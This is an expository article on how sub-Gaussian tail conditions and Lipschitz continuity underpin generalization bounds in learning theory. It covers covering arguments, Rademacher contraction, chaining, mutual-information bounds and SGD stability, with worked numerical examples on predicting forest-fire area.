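# Sub-Gaussian and Lipschitz Assumptions in Learning Theory and When They Are Justified

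## What the two conditions say

Statistical learning theory is the mathematical study of when a rule learned from a sample of data will also work on data outside the sample. Its theorems usually guarantee, for a given number of examples and level of confidence, that the error on new data will exceed the error on the sample by at most a certain amount. These guarantees need assumptions, and two recur across the field. The first is that some random quantity, such as the error on a single example, is *sub-Gaussian*, meaning that extreme values are at least as rare as they would be under some Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. The second is that some function, such as the map from a prediction to its error, is *Lipschitz*, meaning that its output changes at a bounded rate as its input changes.

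Each condition comes with a constant, and the size of that constant often matters more than whether the condition holds. Any quantity with a smallest and a largest possible value is sub-Gaussian with some constant, and any function with a continuous derivative is Lipschitz with some constant on a closed, bounded interval. If the constant is enormous, a theorem that depends on it is still true, but its bound may be too loose to be useful.

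### A small prediction task

Our example is a task mentioned in *CPSC 532D — Statistical Learning Theory* (Sutherland, 2024), which is to predict how many hectares of a large area will burn in forest fires in a given year from a list of summary features of the area. Let x be the features, y the number of hectares burned, and h a predictor, so that h(x) is its prediction. A *loss* is a number that scores one prediction on one example, with lower being better. One possible loss is the absolute difference between h(x) and y.

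Suppose the pairs (x, y) are drawn independently from a single unknown distribution. The *population risk* of h is its average loss over that distribution, which the forecaster cares about but cannot compute. The *empirical risk* is its average loss over the n examples in the sample. *Empirical risk minimization* (ERM) means choosing the predictor with the lowest empirical risk from some class of candidates. Ordinary least squares is ERM with squared loss and linear predictors.

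The *generalization gap* is the population risk minus the empirical risk of the predictor that ERM, or any other method, returns. It can be very large, as when Sutherland fits polynomials to a few noisy points around a cubic curve. The polynomial of degree 3 has a mean squared error of 0.23 on the training points and 0.34 on test points. At degree 14, the training error falls to 0.00 and the test error rises to about 778,000.

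For a predictor fixed before seeing the data, the gap is easy to control because the empirical risk is an average of n independent losses. The predictor that ERM returns depends on every example in the sample, so its losses on that sample are no longer independent and this argument no longer applies. The usual solution is to prove *uniform convergence*, which means that the empirical risk is close to the population risk for every predictor in the class at once. If the two differ by at most ε for every predictor, the ERM predictor has population risk at most ε above its own empirical risk. That empirical risk is no higher than the best predictor's empirical risk, which is at most ε above the best predictor's population risk. The ERM predictor's population risk is therefore within 2ε of the lowest in the class.

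A sub-Gaussian assumption controls how fast the empirical risk of one predictor converges to its expected value, and a Lipschitz assumption extends the result from a finite set of predictors to all predictors near them.

### Sub-Gaussian tails

A random variable X with mean EX is sub-Gaussian with constant σ if

E exp(λ(X − EX)) ≤ exp(λ²σ²/2) for every real number λ.

The left side, as a function of λ, is the moment-generating function of the centred variable. The exponential gives large deviations more weight as λ grows, so requiring the inequality for every λ limits deviations of every size. A Gaussian with standard deviation σ satisfies it with equality. The sub-Gaussian constant of X is the smallest σ for which the inequality holds. Many papers state results in terms of σ², called the *variance proxy*. A Taylor expansion of both sides around λ = 0 shows that the constant is at least the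 standard deviation of X, but it can be much larger.

The notion goes back to Kahane's 1960 paper on Fourier series with random coefficients, *Propriétés locales des fonctions à séries de Fourier aléatoires*. Kahane's version requires E exp(cX²) to be finite for some c > 0. For a variable with mean zero, this is equivalent to the inequality above, as Bobkov, Chistyakov and Götze (2023) recall in *Strictly subgaussian probability distributions*.

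The definition is convenient for proofs, and a short argument turns it into a statement about tails. For positive λ, the deviation X − EX is at least t exactly when exp(λ(X − EX)) is at least exp(λt). Markov's inequality says that a nonnegative variable reaches a level a with probability at most its mean divided by a. The probability in question is therefore at most exp(λ²σ²/2 − λt), and the choice λ = t/σ² makes this smallest:

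P(X − EX ≥ t) ≤ exp(−t²/(2σ²)).

The same bound holds for deviations below the mean. Rigollet and Hütter (2023), in *High-Dimensional Statistics*, also bound the moments: for a centred X, the k-th root of E|X|^k is at most about 1.44·σ·√k for every k ≥ 2, so the moments grow no faster than a Gaussian's, up to a constant factor. They also prove a converse, that a variable satisfying the two tail bounds with σ satisfies the original definition with a constant of at most √8·σ. Textbooks therefore treat the definition, the tail bounds and the moment bound as equivalent "up to constants". This is harmless if only the rate of convergence matters, but when calculating how much data to collect, a factor of 8 in σ² multiplies the required sample size by 8.

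Averaging n independent copies of X divides the constant by √n. It follows that the sample average lies within ε of the true mean, with probability at least 1 − δ, as soon as

n ≥ 2σ² ln(2/δ)/ε².

The advantage over weaker assumptions comes from the term ln(2/δ). If we assume only finite variance, Chebyshev's inequality gives an error proportional to 1/√δ, while the sub-Gaussian bound has the factor √(2 ln(1/δ)). In Sutherland's table, at δ = 0.00001, the first factor is 316.2 and the second is 4.8. Uniform convergence needs very small values of δ because the total allowed probability of failure has to cover many predictors at once.

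Not every distribution has such thin tails. The table below compares a standard Gaussian with one example from each of three heavier classes.

| Class | Example | P(size > 10) | P(size > 100) | Finite moments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Gaussian | Standard Gaussian | about 10⁻²³ | below 10⁻²¹⁷³ | All |
| Sub-exponential | Laplace, with tail exp(−t) | 0.00005 | about 10⁻⁴⁴ | All |
| Finite variance only | Power law, with tail t⁻³ for t ≥ 1 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | Orders below 3 |
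| Infinite variance | Power law, with tail t⁻¹·⁵ for t ≥ 1 | 0.03 | 0.001 | Orders below 1.5 |

A *sub-exponential* variable has tails that decay at least as fast as those of some exponential distribution. (The word has nearly the opposite meaning in the literature on heavy tails.) The moment-generating function of the Laplace distribution is 1/(1 − λ²), finite only for λ between −1 and 1, so no σ satisfies the sub-Gaussian definition for all λ. Averages of sub-exponential variables still behave like Gaussian variables for small deviations, but the probability of large deviations decays more slowly, at an exponential rate.

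The two power laws are *heavy-tailed*: their tails decay more slowly than any exponential, and the moment-generating function is infinite for every positive λ. A power law's exponent is its *tail index*, and moments of higher order than the index are infinite. With an index of 3, the variance is finite. With an index of 1.5, the mean is finite but the variance is infinite, so even Chebyshev's inequality gives no useful bound.

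### Bounded variables, and a rare large loss

The most common way to obtain a sub-Gaussian constant is Hoeffding's lemma, by which a variable that always stays within an interval of width w is sub-Gaussian with constant at most w/2. Rigollet and Hütter prove it by differentiating the logarithm of the moment-generating function twice in λ. The second derivative is the variance of X under a reweighted distribution that gives extra weight to values with a large exp(λX). Reweighting cannot move X outside its interval, and a variable on an interval of width w has variance at most w²/4. Integrating this bound twice gives λ²w²/8, which matches the bound in the definition with σ = w/2.

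The lemma uses only the range of X, so for a loss of 0 or 1 it gives σ ≤ 1/2 for any predictor and any data. A fair coin attains this bound, and its constant equals its standard deviation. According to *On strict sub-Gaussianity, optimal proxy variance and symmetry for bounded random variables* (2019), variables from several standard bounded families, including the Bernoulli, beta and triangular, have a constant equal to their standard deviation exactly when they are symmetric. Symmetry is not enough in general. Atouani, Marchal and Arbel (2025), in *Optimal sub-Gaussian variance proxy for 3-mass distributions*, study a symmetric variable that takes the values −1 and 1 with probability p each and 0 otherwise. Its constant equals its standard deviation if and only if p is at least 1/6.

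A loss's sub-Gaussian constant can be much larger than its standard deviation when large losses are rare. Suppose a fire predictor has a loss of 1,000 with probability one in a million and 0 otherwise. The mean loss is 0.001 and the standard deviation is almost exactly 1. Hoeffding's lemma shows that the sub-Gaussian constant is at most 500.

How much of that 500 is slack? The tail bound already gives a floor. The loss exceeds its mean by about 1,000 with probability 10⁻⁶, so exp(−1,000²/(2σ²)) must be at least 10⁻⁶, which forces σ² to be at least 1,000²/(2 ln 10⁶), or about 36,200. A formula of Kearns and Saul from 1998 confirms that this is also enough. For a variable equal to 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, the optimal value is

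σ² = (1 − 2p)/(2 ln((1 − p)/p)).

Bobkov and colleagues remark that Kearns and Saul did not prove the formula rigorously. *Convex-Order Comparison under Bernstein Moment Bounds* (2026) cites two papers from 2013 for the fact that no smaller value works. For p equal to one in a million and a loss of 1,000, the formula multiplied by 1,000² gives σ² ≈ 36,200, or σ ≈ 190.

The number follows from the definition. At λ ≈ 0.0276, the rare loss contributes exp(27.6), or about 10¹², with probability 10⁻⁶, so the left side of the inequality is about a million. For a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, it would be 1.0004.

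To estimate the mean loss to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, the rule n ≥ 2σ² ln(2/δ)/ε² requires 738 examples if σ is 1. It requires about 27 million with the optimal constant, some 36,000 times as many, and 184 million with Hoeffding's constant of 500.

The figure of 27 million examples is wildly pessimistic at 95% confidence, but the sub-Gaussian constant behind it has to be valid at every confidence level, and here the extreme levels set its size. A sample of 738 examples contains no rare loss more than 99.9% of the time, and the estimate is then 0, which is off by only 0.001. Now suppose someone wants a failure probability of 0.0001 and sets σ = 1 in the rule, as if the losses were Gaussian. The rule then gives a sample size of 1,981. The chance that at least one of these examples has the large loss is about 0.2%, twenty times the intended failure probability, and a single large loss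 moves the average by 0.5, five times the tolerance.

### Lipschitz functions and the common losses

A function f is Lipschitz with constant L if the distance between f(a) and f(b) is never more than L times the distance between a and b. If f is continuous on an interval and differentiable except perhaps at a few corners, the smallest such L is its steepest slope. Continuity is needed because a step function has slope zero everywhere except at its jump, yet is not Lipschitz. Two inputs on either side of the jump can be arbitrarily close while their outputs stay a full step apart.

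The steepest slope of each standard loss determines whether it is Lipschitz. In the table, ŷ is the prediction and u = ŷ − y is the error. For the hinge, logistic and zero-one losses, y is a label of −1 or 1 and ŷ is a score whose sign gives the predicted label. For log loss, q is the probability the predictor assigned to the true label. The last column shows whether the slope is itself Lipschitz, a property called *smoothness*.

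| Loss | Formula | Lipschitz in the prediction? | Smooth in the prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | abs(u) | Yes, L = 1 | No, corner at u = 0 |
| Huber, threshold κ | u²/2 up to abs(u) = κ, then κ·abs(u) − κ²/2 | Yes, L = κ | Yes, constant 1 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − yŷ) | Yes, L = 1 | No, corner at yŷ = 1 |
| Logistic | ln(1 + exp(−yŷ)) | Yes, L = 1 | Yes, constant 1/4 |
| Squared | u²/2 | Only on a bounded domain: L = R while abs(u) ≤ R | Yes, constant 1 |
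| Zero-one | 1 if the sign of ŷ is wrong, otherwise 0 | No, jump at ŷ = 0 | No |
| Log loss | −ln q | Only away from zero: L = 1/ε while q ≥ ε | Only away from zero: 1/ε² while q ≥ ε |

Neither smoothness nor Lipschitz continuity implies the other. Squared loss is smooth but not Lipschitz, and the reverse is true of absolute loss. Huber loss has both properties because it is quadratic near zero and linear further out.

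The last row needs explanation because log loss and logistic loss are the same loss in different variables. If the predictor turns a score into a probability by q = 1/(1 + exp(−yŷ)), then −ln q is the logistic loss. Its slope as a function of q is −1/q, which is unbounded as q approaches 0. But q changes with the signed score yŷ at the rate q(1 − q), so the slope of the loss as a function of the signed score is −(1 − q), which is never larger than 1 in size. Whether the loss is Lipschitz therefore depends on what counts as the prediction. If the predictor outputs probabilities, they need some floor ε > 0 to make the loss Lipschitz, and a floor of 0.001 gives L = 1,000 even though the loss then never exceeds about 6.9.

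Neither condition implies the other. Zero-one loss is not Lipschitz, but it is always sub-Gaussian because it is bounded. Absolute loss is Lipschitz with the best constant in the table, but if the burnt area y has infinite variance, so does the loss, which therefore can't be sub-Gaussian.

### Four Lipschitz constants in one model

Papers apply the word "Lipschitz" to at least four functions, whose constants can differ by orders of magnitude within one model. Suppose a linear classifier with score w·x and logistic loss predicts whether an area will have a large fire. Its weight vector w has length 3, and the feature vector x of some area has length 20.

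As a function of the prediction, the loss has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. This bound depends only on the loss formula, not on the data or the training.

The same loss can be much steeper as a function of the parameters. Moving the weights from w to v changes the score by (v − w)·x, which is at most 20 times the distance between w and v in absolute value, so the constant for this example can be as large as 20. Sutherland shows more generally that the population risk of a linear predictor is Lipschitz in the weights, with a constant equal to the loss's constant times the average length of the inputs. Covering arguments over the parameter space use this constant.

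A third case treats the predictor as a function of its input. Since w has length 3, changing the features from x to x′ changes the score by at most 3 times the distance between them. This constant depends on the trained predictor, so it isn't known before training unless the training method enforces a limit.

Finally, the Lipschitz constant of the loss gradient, as a function of the parameters, is the smoothness constant used in theorems about gradient descent. For logistic loss with a linear score, it is at most a quarter of the squared length of x, here 100.

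One model therefore has constants of 1, 20, 3 and 100, and a change of units affects each differently. If the forecaster records every feature in a unit a tenth as large, the numbers in x grow tenfold, so the 20 becomes 200 and the 100 becomes 10,000. The weights that give the same predictions shrink tenfold, so the 3 becomes 0.3, while the 1 does not change.

### What exactly is sub-Gaussian

A theorem's sub-Gaussian assumption may likewise apply to the inputs, label noise, losses or gradient noise, and an assumption about one seldom determines whether the others are sub-Gaussian.

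An input vector x is sub-Gaussian, under the standard definition, if its projection onto every unit vector is sub-Gaussian with the same constant. Regression theory often assumes this, and *Generic Error Bounds for the Generalized Lasso with Sub-Exponential Data* (2020) relaxes the assumption to sub-exponential inputs. Label noise is y − E[y | x], the part of y that x does not determine. In the fire example, it would include the effect of a lightning strike that no feature predicts.

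Uniform convergence requires the loss of each fixed predictor to be sub-Gaussian, with the same σ for the whole class. Even Gaussian noise does not guarantee this under squared loss. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) states that the square of a variable is sub-exponential exactly when the variable is sub-Gaussian. If the prediction errors are Gaussian with mean zero, the squared losses follow a scaled chi-squared distribution, the classical example in *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) of a distribution whose tails are too heavy to be sub-Gaussian.

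Bounding the inputs can give a better result. If the features have length at most C and the weights length at most B, Sutherland calculates that the logistic losses lie in an interval of width exactly BC, so Hoeffding's lemma gives σ ≤ BC/2. With C = 20 and B = 3, this bound is 30, although the loss may typically be well below 1.

A Lipschitz function can also preserve sub-Gaussianity. *Subgaussian sequences in probability and Fourier analysis* (Pisier, 2016) proves that a function with Lipschitz constant 1, applied to a vector of independent standard Gaussians of any dimension, is sub-Gaussian with constant at most 1. This result is specific to Gaussian vectors and does not hold for sub-Gaussian inputs in general.

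*Gradient noise* is the difference between the gradient on a mini-batch, a small random subset of the training data, and the gradient on all the training data. The training set and current parameters are held fixed, so the only randomness is in the choice of mini-batch. For squared loss and a linear predictor, each example contributes the prediction error times x, so its contribution is especially large when both the error and the features are large. But a finite training set has only finitely many mini-batches, so for any given parameters the gradient noise is bounded, and therefore sub-Gaussian with some constant, even if the data came from a distribution with infinite variance.

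## How the conditions yield guarantees for a whole class of predictors

The rule n ≥ 2σ² ln(2/δ)/ε² applies to a single predictor fixed before seeing the data. The simplest way to extend it to a whole class is to apply the same tail bound to a finite set of representative predictors, then use Lipschitz continuity to bound the error of the rest.

Suppose each predictor has a parameter vector w of d numbers that lies in a ball of radius R. Assume that the loss on every example is L-Lipschitz in w, and that for every fixed w the loss on a random example is sub-Gaussian with constant σ. Let Δ(w) be the population risk of w minus its empirical risk. The aim is to bound |Δ(w)| for every w at once.

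### From one predictor to finitely many

For one fixed w, the empirical risk has a sub-Gaussian constant of σ/√n, so the tail bound, applied once in each direction, gives

P(|Δ(w)| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−nt²/(2σ²)).

Textbooks call this a *Chernoff bound*. Now take N predictors. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities (the *union bound*), so the chance that any of the N gaps reaches t is at most 2N exp(−nt²/(2σ²)). Setting this equal to δ and solving for t shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every one of the N gaps is at most

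σ√(2(ln N + ln(2/δ))/n).

Under the sub-Gaussian assumption, the bound depends on the number of predictors, N, only through a logarithm. Chebyshev's inequality would instead give a factor of √(N/δ). For a million predictors and δ = 0.05, that factor is about 4,500, compared with 5.9 under the sub-Gaussian assumption.

The ln N term can still be large. Every model stored on a computer belongs to a finite class, so the union bound applies even to neural networks. Sutherland applies it to a network that takes up 100 megabytes, or 800 million bits, which makes ln N about 554 million. The bound then requires some 28 billion examples to guarantee, with a probability of only 50%, that ERM comes within 20 percentage points of the lowest error rate in the class. Much of this number is an artifact of the union bound, which counts two networks that differ by 0.00001 in one parameter as separate chances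 of failure even though their losses are almost the same.

### Covering the ball

A *cover* of the ball at radius ε is a finite set of points such that every w in the ball lies within ε of at least one of them. The *covering number* is the size of the smallest cover. Sutherland bounds it by comparing volumes. Keep adding points to the ball, each more than ε away from all the others, until no more will fit. These points form a cover, because any w farther than ε from all of them could have joined the set. Balls of radius ε/2 around the points do not overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius R + ε/2. Since volume in d dimensions grows as the d-th power of the radius, the number of points is at most

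((R + ε/2)/(ε/2))^d = (1 + 2R/ε)^d.

A similar comparison shows that every cover has at least (R/ε)^d points, so no cleverer choice of points avoids the exponential growth in d.

The Lipschitz assumption takes care of every w outside the cover. Moving from w to the nearest cover point changes the population risk by at most Lε and the empirical risk by at most Lε, so it changes Δ by at most 2Lε. With probability at least 1 − δ, every w in the ball therefore satisfies

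|Δ(w)| ≤ σ√(2(d ln(1 + 2R/ε) + ln(2/δ))/n) + 2Lε.

The table evaluates this bound for d = 100, R = 1, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.05.

| σ | L | ε | Points in the cover | Square-root term | 2Lε | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 0.01 | about 10²³⁰ | 0.052 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| 1/2 | 1,000 | 0.00001 | about 10⁵³⁰ | 0.078 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.01 | about 10²³⁰ | 5.17 | 0.02 | 5.19 |

For one fixed predictor, the same sample gives a bound of 0.004 when σ = 1/2. The bound for the entire ball is about 17 times looser, which is modest given that it must hold for 10²³⁰ representatives.

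The radius ε appears only in the proof, so anyone applying the theorem can choose it freely. If L is a thousand times larger, making the cover a thousand times finer keeps 2Lε the same and adds only d ln 1,000 under the square root. The bound therefore depends on L through a logarithm, whereas σ multiplies the main term. With σ = 1/2, L would have to exceed 10⁸³⁰ before the bound reached 1, while with L = 1, a σ of about 9.5 is enough.

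Sutherland's version for linear predictors has the Lipschitz constant L as a multiplier because its radius does not depend on L. This makes the formula simpler but the bound looser when L is large.

This comparison holds σ fixed while L changes, which is often unrealistic. For the logistic fire classifier, where L is 20 and the bound on σ is 30, longer feature vectors raise both. A loss with L = 1,000 and σ = 1/2 must change quickly within a narrow range. One example is a *ramp loss* that equals 1 when the score has the wrong sign, falls linearly to 0 as the score moves 0.001 to the correct side, and then stays at 0. Its slope reaches 1,000, but its values lie between 0 and 1, so σ is at most 1/2.

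### Where the Lipschitz constant multiplies the bound

The covering bound depends on the number of parameters d even when the predictors are simple. For linear predictors with bounded weights, a different argument removes d, but L then multiplies the bound.

*Rademacher complexity* measures how well a class of functions can correlate with random noise. For each of the n examples, a fair coin toss gives a sign sᵢ, either 1 or −1. For given signs, consider the largest value of (1/n) Σ sᵢh(xᵢ) over all predictors h in the class. The Rademacher complexity is the average of that largest value over all coin tosses. A class with one predictor has complexity 0, and a class that can produce every pattern of 1s and −1s on the sample has complexity 1.

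A step called *symmetrization* connects this to generalization. It first replaces the population risk with the average loss on a second, imaginary sample of n examples. Swapping the i-th examples of the two samples leaves their joint distribution unchanged, so multiplying each difference in loss by a random sign doesn't change the expected result. Separating the terms for the two samples then shows that the expected largest gap in the class is at most twice the expected Rademacher complexity of the losses.

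The remaining quantity is the complexity of the losses, which is harder to calculate than the complexity of the predictions. The *contraction lemma*, usually credited to Michel Talagrand, relates the two. If the loss is L-Lipschitz in the prediction, the complexity of the losses is at most L times that of the predictions. The proof handles one example at a time. Let φ be the loss on that example, and let a and b be the predictions of two predictors. Averaging over the example's sign gives half the largest value, over all pairs of predictors, of φ(a) − φ(b) plus terms from the other examples. The difference φ(a) − φ(b) is at most L|a − b|. Swapping the two predictors reverses the sign of a − b without affecting the other terms, so the largest value is the same with L(a − b) in place of L|a − b|. The result is the same expression with the loss on this example replaced by L times the prediction.

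Linear predictors make the remaining calculation short. If the weights have length at most B, the largest value of w · Σ sᵢxᵢ is B times the length of the vector Σ sᵢxᵢ. Random signs cancel the cross terms on average, so the expected squared length of this vector is the sum of the squared lengths of the xᵢ. If every feature vector has length at most C, the complexity is at most BC/√n, and the expected largest gap is at most

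2LBC/√n.

For the fire classifier, with L = 1, B = 3 and C = 20, the bound is 0.38 at n = 100,000. Reducing it to 0.1 requires 1.44 million examples. If L were 10, it would require 144 million.

Which method gives the tighter bound depends on the slope L of the loss and the number of parameters. Take a ramp loss with B = C = 1, d = 100 and n = 100,000. At L = 1, contraction bounds the expected gap by 0.006 and covering bounds it by 0.07. The two bounds are roughly equal near L = 10. At L = 1,000, the contraction bound is 6.3, which is vacuous, while the covering bound is still only 0.10. With 10,000 parameters, the covering bound at L = 1 rises to 0.54 and the contraction bound does not change.

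The two conditions also play separate roles in the contraction argument. Sutherland shows that the root-mean-square length of the feature vectors can replace C in the bound on the expected gap, so individual vectors need not be bounded. Features with a tail index of 3 have a finite mean square, so the bound covers them even though they are far from sub-Gaussian. Stronger tail assumptions help when the guarantee must hold with high probability. For a loss between 0 and 1, replacing one example changes the largest gap by at most 1/n. McDiarmid's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's bound from averages to any function with this property, then adds √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to the expected gap, or 0.004 in the example above.

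An unbounded loss has no such limit on the effect of one example. Birrell (2025), in *Concentration Inequalities for the Stochastic Optimization of Unbounded Objectives*, proves a version of McDiarmid's inequality in which that effect can depend on the examples, provided its moment-generating function is suitably bounded. The Lipschitz constant can then vary from point to point, but the constant in the exponent is worse than in the classical inequality. Birrell applies the result to denoising score matching, which trains generative models on data with added Gaussian noise. The noise makes the loss unbounded even if the original data are bounded.

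### Chaining

The covering proof needs a finer cover as n grows, which adds a factor of √(ln n) to the bound. *Chaining* removes this factor by using covers at many radii.

We start with one point w₀ at the centre of the ball, then take covers at radius R/2, R/4, R/8 and so on. For any w, let w₁, w₂, w₃, … be its nearest points in these covers. Then Δ(w) equals Δ(w₀) plus the sum of the differences Δ(wₖ) − Δ(wₖ₋₁) along this chain. If the k-th cover has Nₖ points, there are at most Nₖ² links at level k, each no longer than 3R/2ᵏ. The largest of N mean-zero variables, each sub-Gaussian with constant s, has expected value at most s√(2 ln N), whether or not they are independent. If each difference has a sub-Gaussian constant proportional to the length of its link, level k therefore adds at most an amount proportional to 2⁻ᵏ√(ln Nₖ).

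Halving the radius adds about d ln 2 to ln Nₖ but halves the factor in front, so the contributions shrink quickly and their sum is finite. Writing the sum as an integral gives *Dudley's bound*:

expected largest gap ≤ (KL/√n) ∫₀ᴿ √(ln N(r)) dr,

where N(r) is the covering number at radius r and K is a numerical constant. For the d-dimensional ball, the integral is at most about 1.35·R√d. The bound is then proportional to LR√(d/n), with no logarithm of n.

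The argument depends on *sub-Gaussian increments*, meaning that Δ(w) − Δ(v) must be sub-Gaussian with a constant controlled by the distance between w and v. Chen and Shin (2022), in *Random Processes*, and *Chaining and Covering* both state the condition this way. A sub-Gaussian loss at each parameter isn't enough. If Δ(w) and Δ(v) each have constant σ/√n and nothing more is known, their difference could have a constant as large as 2σ/√n, however close w and v are, and the contributions from finer covers would then grow.

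A Lipschitz loss supplies the missing property because, on any example, the losses of w and v differ by at most L times the distance between w and v. By Hoeffding's lemma, the difference is therefore sub-Gaussian with this bound as its constant, and averaging over n examples divides the constant by √n. This works even if the loss has heavy tails, provided its mean is finite. Since Δ(w₀) has mean zero, σ affects only guarantees at a given confidence level, not the bound on the expected gap.

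Chaining improves the rate, but its constants can be large. A standard version of Dudley's bound for Rademacher complexity has a factor of 12, and symmetrization doubles it. With L = R = 1, d = 100 and n = 100,000, the chaining bound is about 1.0, which is 14 times the bound from a single cover. In *High-Dimensional Probability*, Vershynin (2025) also covers the sharper *generic chaining* and uses it to obtain optimal upper and lower bounds.

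### The class of all Lipschitz functions

Every class so far had a formula with d parameters. A weaker assumption concerns only the target, and requires the outcome to be an L-Lipschitz function of d features. The class of such functions is still very large in high dimension.

Suppose the features lie in the d-dimensional unit cube and the predictors are L-Lipschitz functions with values in a bounded interval. If we divide the cube into cells with sides proportional to ε/L, each function changes by at most about ε within a cell, so one rounded value per cell describes it to that accuracy. Once the value in one cell is known, a neighbouring cell has only a few possible values. The number of distinguishable functions is therefore at most exponential in the number of cells, and the logarithm of the covering number is of order (L/ε)^d, up to factors that depend on d.

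For ε = 0.1, the logarithm of the covering number is at most 61 for a ball of parameters with d = 20 and R = 1, but of order 10²⁰ for Lipschitz functions of 20 features with L = 1.

Dudley's integral diverges at zero for this class when d is 2 or more. *Chaining and Covering* gives a version that starts the integral at a small radius τ instead of zero and adds τ to the bound. For d above 2, the best τ makes the bound proportional to L/n^(1/d). Halving the bound requires 2^d times as much data, which is about a thousand times for 10 features and a million times for 20.

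A simple construction shows that a better proof would not solve the problem. It divides the cube into cells of side 2h/L and places a cone-shaped bump of height h and slope L at the centre of each, pointing either up or down. Every choice of directions gives an L-Lipschitz function. With d = 10, L = 1 and h = 0.1, there are 5¹⁰ cells, or about 9.8 million. If the inputs are equally likely to fall at any cell's centre and the outcomes contain no noise, a sample of 4.8 million examples misses at least half of the bumps and gives no information about their directions. Every learning method therefore has an average absolute error of at least 0.05 for some choice of directions. With 20 features, there are about 10¹⁴ cells.

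### How much the predictor reveals about the sample

Uniform convergence covers predictors that the learning method might never return. A more targeted approach is to measure how strongly the returned predictor depends on the sample.

One measure is the *mutual information* I(S; W) between the sample S and the learned parameters W. It is zero if the method ignores the data, and at most ln k if the method can return only k different predictors. As Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, prove, if the loss at each fixed w is sub-Gaussian with constant σ, then the expected generalization gap is at most

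σ√(2I(S; W)/n)

in absolute value. The proof uses the Donsker–Varadhan inequality. For any function F of S and W, the mean of F is at most I(S; W) plus the logarithm of the mean of exp(F) for an independent pair with the same separate distributions. Let F be λ times the population risk of W minus its empirical risk on S. For an independent pair, the definition of sub-Gaussianity bounds the logarithm by λ²σ²/(2n). The expected gap is therefore at most I(S; W)/λ + λσ²/(2n), and the best choice of λ gives the theorem.

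Xu and Raginsky apply the inequality to the empirical risk alone, treating it as sub-Gaussian with constant σ/√n even when W is random. This assumption can fail because the population risk varies with W. Subtracting the population risk, as above, fixes this step without changing the theorem.

If the method rounds its output to the nearest point of the cover with 201¹⁰⁰ points, the mutual information between its output and the sample is at most 530. With σ = 1/2 and n = 100,000, the bound is then 0.05, the same as the square-root term in the covering proof. If the mutual information is only 10, the bound falls to 0.007. The bound is still proportional to σ, so a large σ weakens it as before.

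High confidence is much more expensive here. To keep the gap below α with probability at least 1 − δ, Xu and Raginsky's theorem requires

n = (8σ²/α²)(I(S; W)/δ + ln(2/δ)).

The theorem divides the information by δ, whereas the union bound depends on δ only through log(1/δ). For α = 0.1, δ = 0.05, σ = 1/2 and an information of 530, the theorem requires 2.1 million examples, while the union bound over the same cover requires 27,000.

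The mutual information can also be infinite. In *Block-Sample MAC-Bayes Generalization Bounds*, Frey, Zhu and Gastpar (2026) study estimating the mean of a Gaussian by the sample average, with a squared loss capped at 1. The sample determines this continuous output exactly, so I(S; W) is infinite, even though averaging overfits very little. *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error* (2019) instead uses the information between the output and one example at a time. In the Gaussian case, this information is about 1/(2n), and the resulting bound is about 1/(2√n), or 0.0016 at n = 100,000. Frey and colleagues generalize this approach to blocks of several examples. The sub-Gaussian assumption remains common in such work. For example, *The geometry of invariant learning* (2026) uses it to analyse data augmentation, the practice of adding altered copies of the training examples.

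Bounding the gap this way does not require Lipschitz continuity, but Xu and Raginsky need it to show that a method finds a good predictor in a continuous class. They analyse the Gibbs algorithm, which draws w at random and favours values with low empirical risk. It will almost never draw the best w exactly, but Lipschitz continuity ensures that nearby values perform nearly as well. For a loss between 0 and 1, the bound on the excess over the lowest population risk is proportional to √L·(d/n)^(1/4). With L = 1, d = 100 and n = 100,000, the bound is 0.27 even if the algorithm's prior distribution is centred on the best w.

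### Stability of stochastic gradient descent

Another way to measure dependence on the sample is to replace one training example and see how much the learned predictor changes. A method is *uniformly stable* with constant s if such a replacement never changes its expected loss on any example by more than s, where the expectation is over the method's random choices. The expected generalization gap is then at most s, because a training example and a fresh one come from the same distribution, so exchanging them turns a training loss into a test loss, and stability limits the difference.

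Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, apply this to *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), which repeatedly picks a training example at random and moves the parameters a small step against the gradient of its loss. Suppose the loss is convex (bowl-shaped) in the parameters, L-Lipschitz and smooth with constant β, and no step size exceeds 2/β. Run SGD on two samples that differ in one example, with the same random picks. At each step there are two possibilities:

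- With probability 1 − 1/n, both runs use an example that the samples share. Convexity and smoothness ensure that the step does not push the two parameter vectors apart.
- With probability 1/n, the runs use the example that differs. Each gradient has length at most L, so a step of size α increases the distance by at most 2αL.

The expected distance at the end is at most 2L/n times the sum of the step sizes. Converting distance into loss costs another factor of L, which gives

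expected gap ≤ (2L²/n) × (sum of the step sizes).

The bound doesn't depend on the dimension or σ, but it grows with L². The logistic fire classifier has L = 20 and β = 100, so steps of 0.01 are allowed. One pass through the data takes n steps, and the bound is 2 × 400 × 0.01 = 8, whatever the sample size. With n = 100,000, SGD would have to stop after 1,250 steps or use smaller steps to bring the bound down to 0.1. If the loss is also strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward at a rate of at least γ everywhere, the two runs move closer together at every step that uses a shared example. The bound is then 2L²/(γn), however long training lasts. A strongly convex function cannot be Lipschitz on the whole space, so Hardt and colleagues confine the parameters to a bounded set.

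Neural networks have non-convex losses, for which a shared step can multiply the distance between the runs by up to 1 + αβ. Hardt and colleagues exploit the fact that SGD usually takes many steps before it meets the differing example. For a loss between 0 and 1 and step sizes of at most c/t at step t, they obtain after T steps

expected gap ≤ ((1 + 1/(βc))/(n − 1)) · (2cL²)^(1/(βc+1)) · T^(βc/(βc+1)).

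With L = 20, β = 100 and n = T = 100,000, the bound is 0.02 for c = 0.01 and 0.58 for c = 0.1. It is low for c = 0.01 because the steps are so small that they sum to 0.12 over the entire run. At c = 0.1, doubling β raises the bound by 30% and doubling L raises it by 13%, so smoothness matters more than the Lipschitz constant here.

Gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient above a set length, limits how far one step can move the parameters, but it does not change the loss. Hardt and colleagues suggest that clipping directly limits the L in their bounds, but converting a distance between parameters into a difference in loss still requires the loss itself to be Lipschitz.

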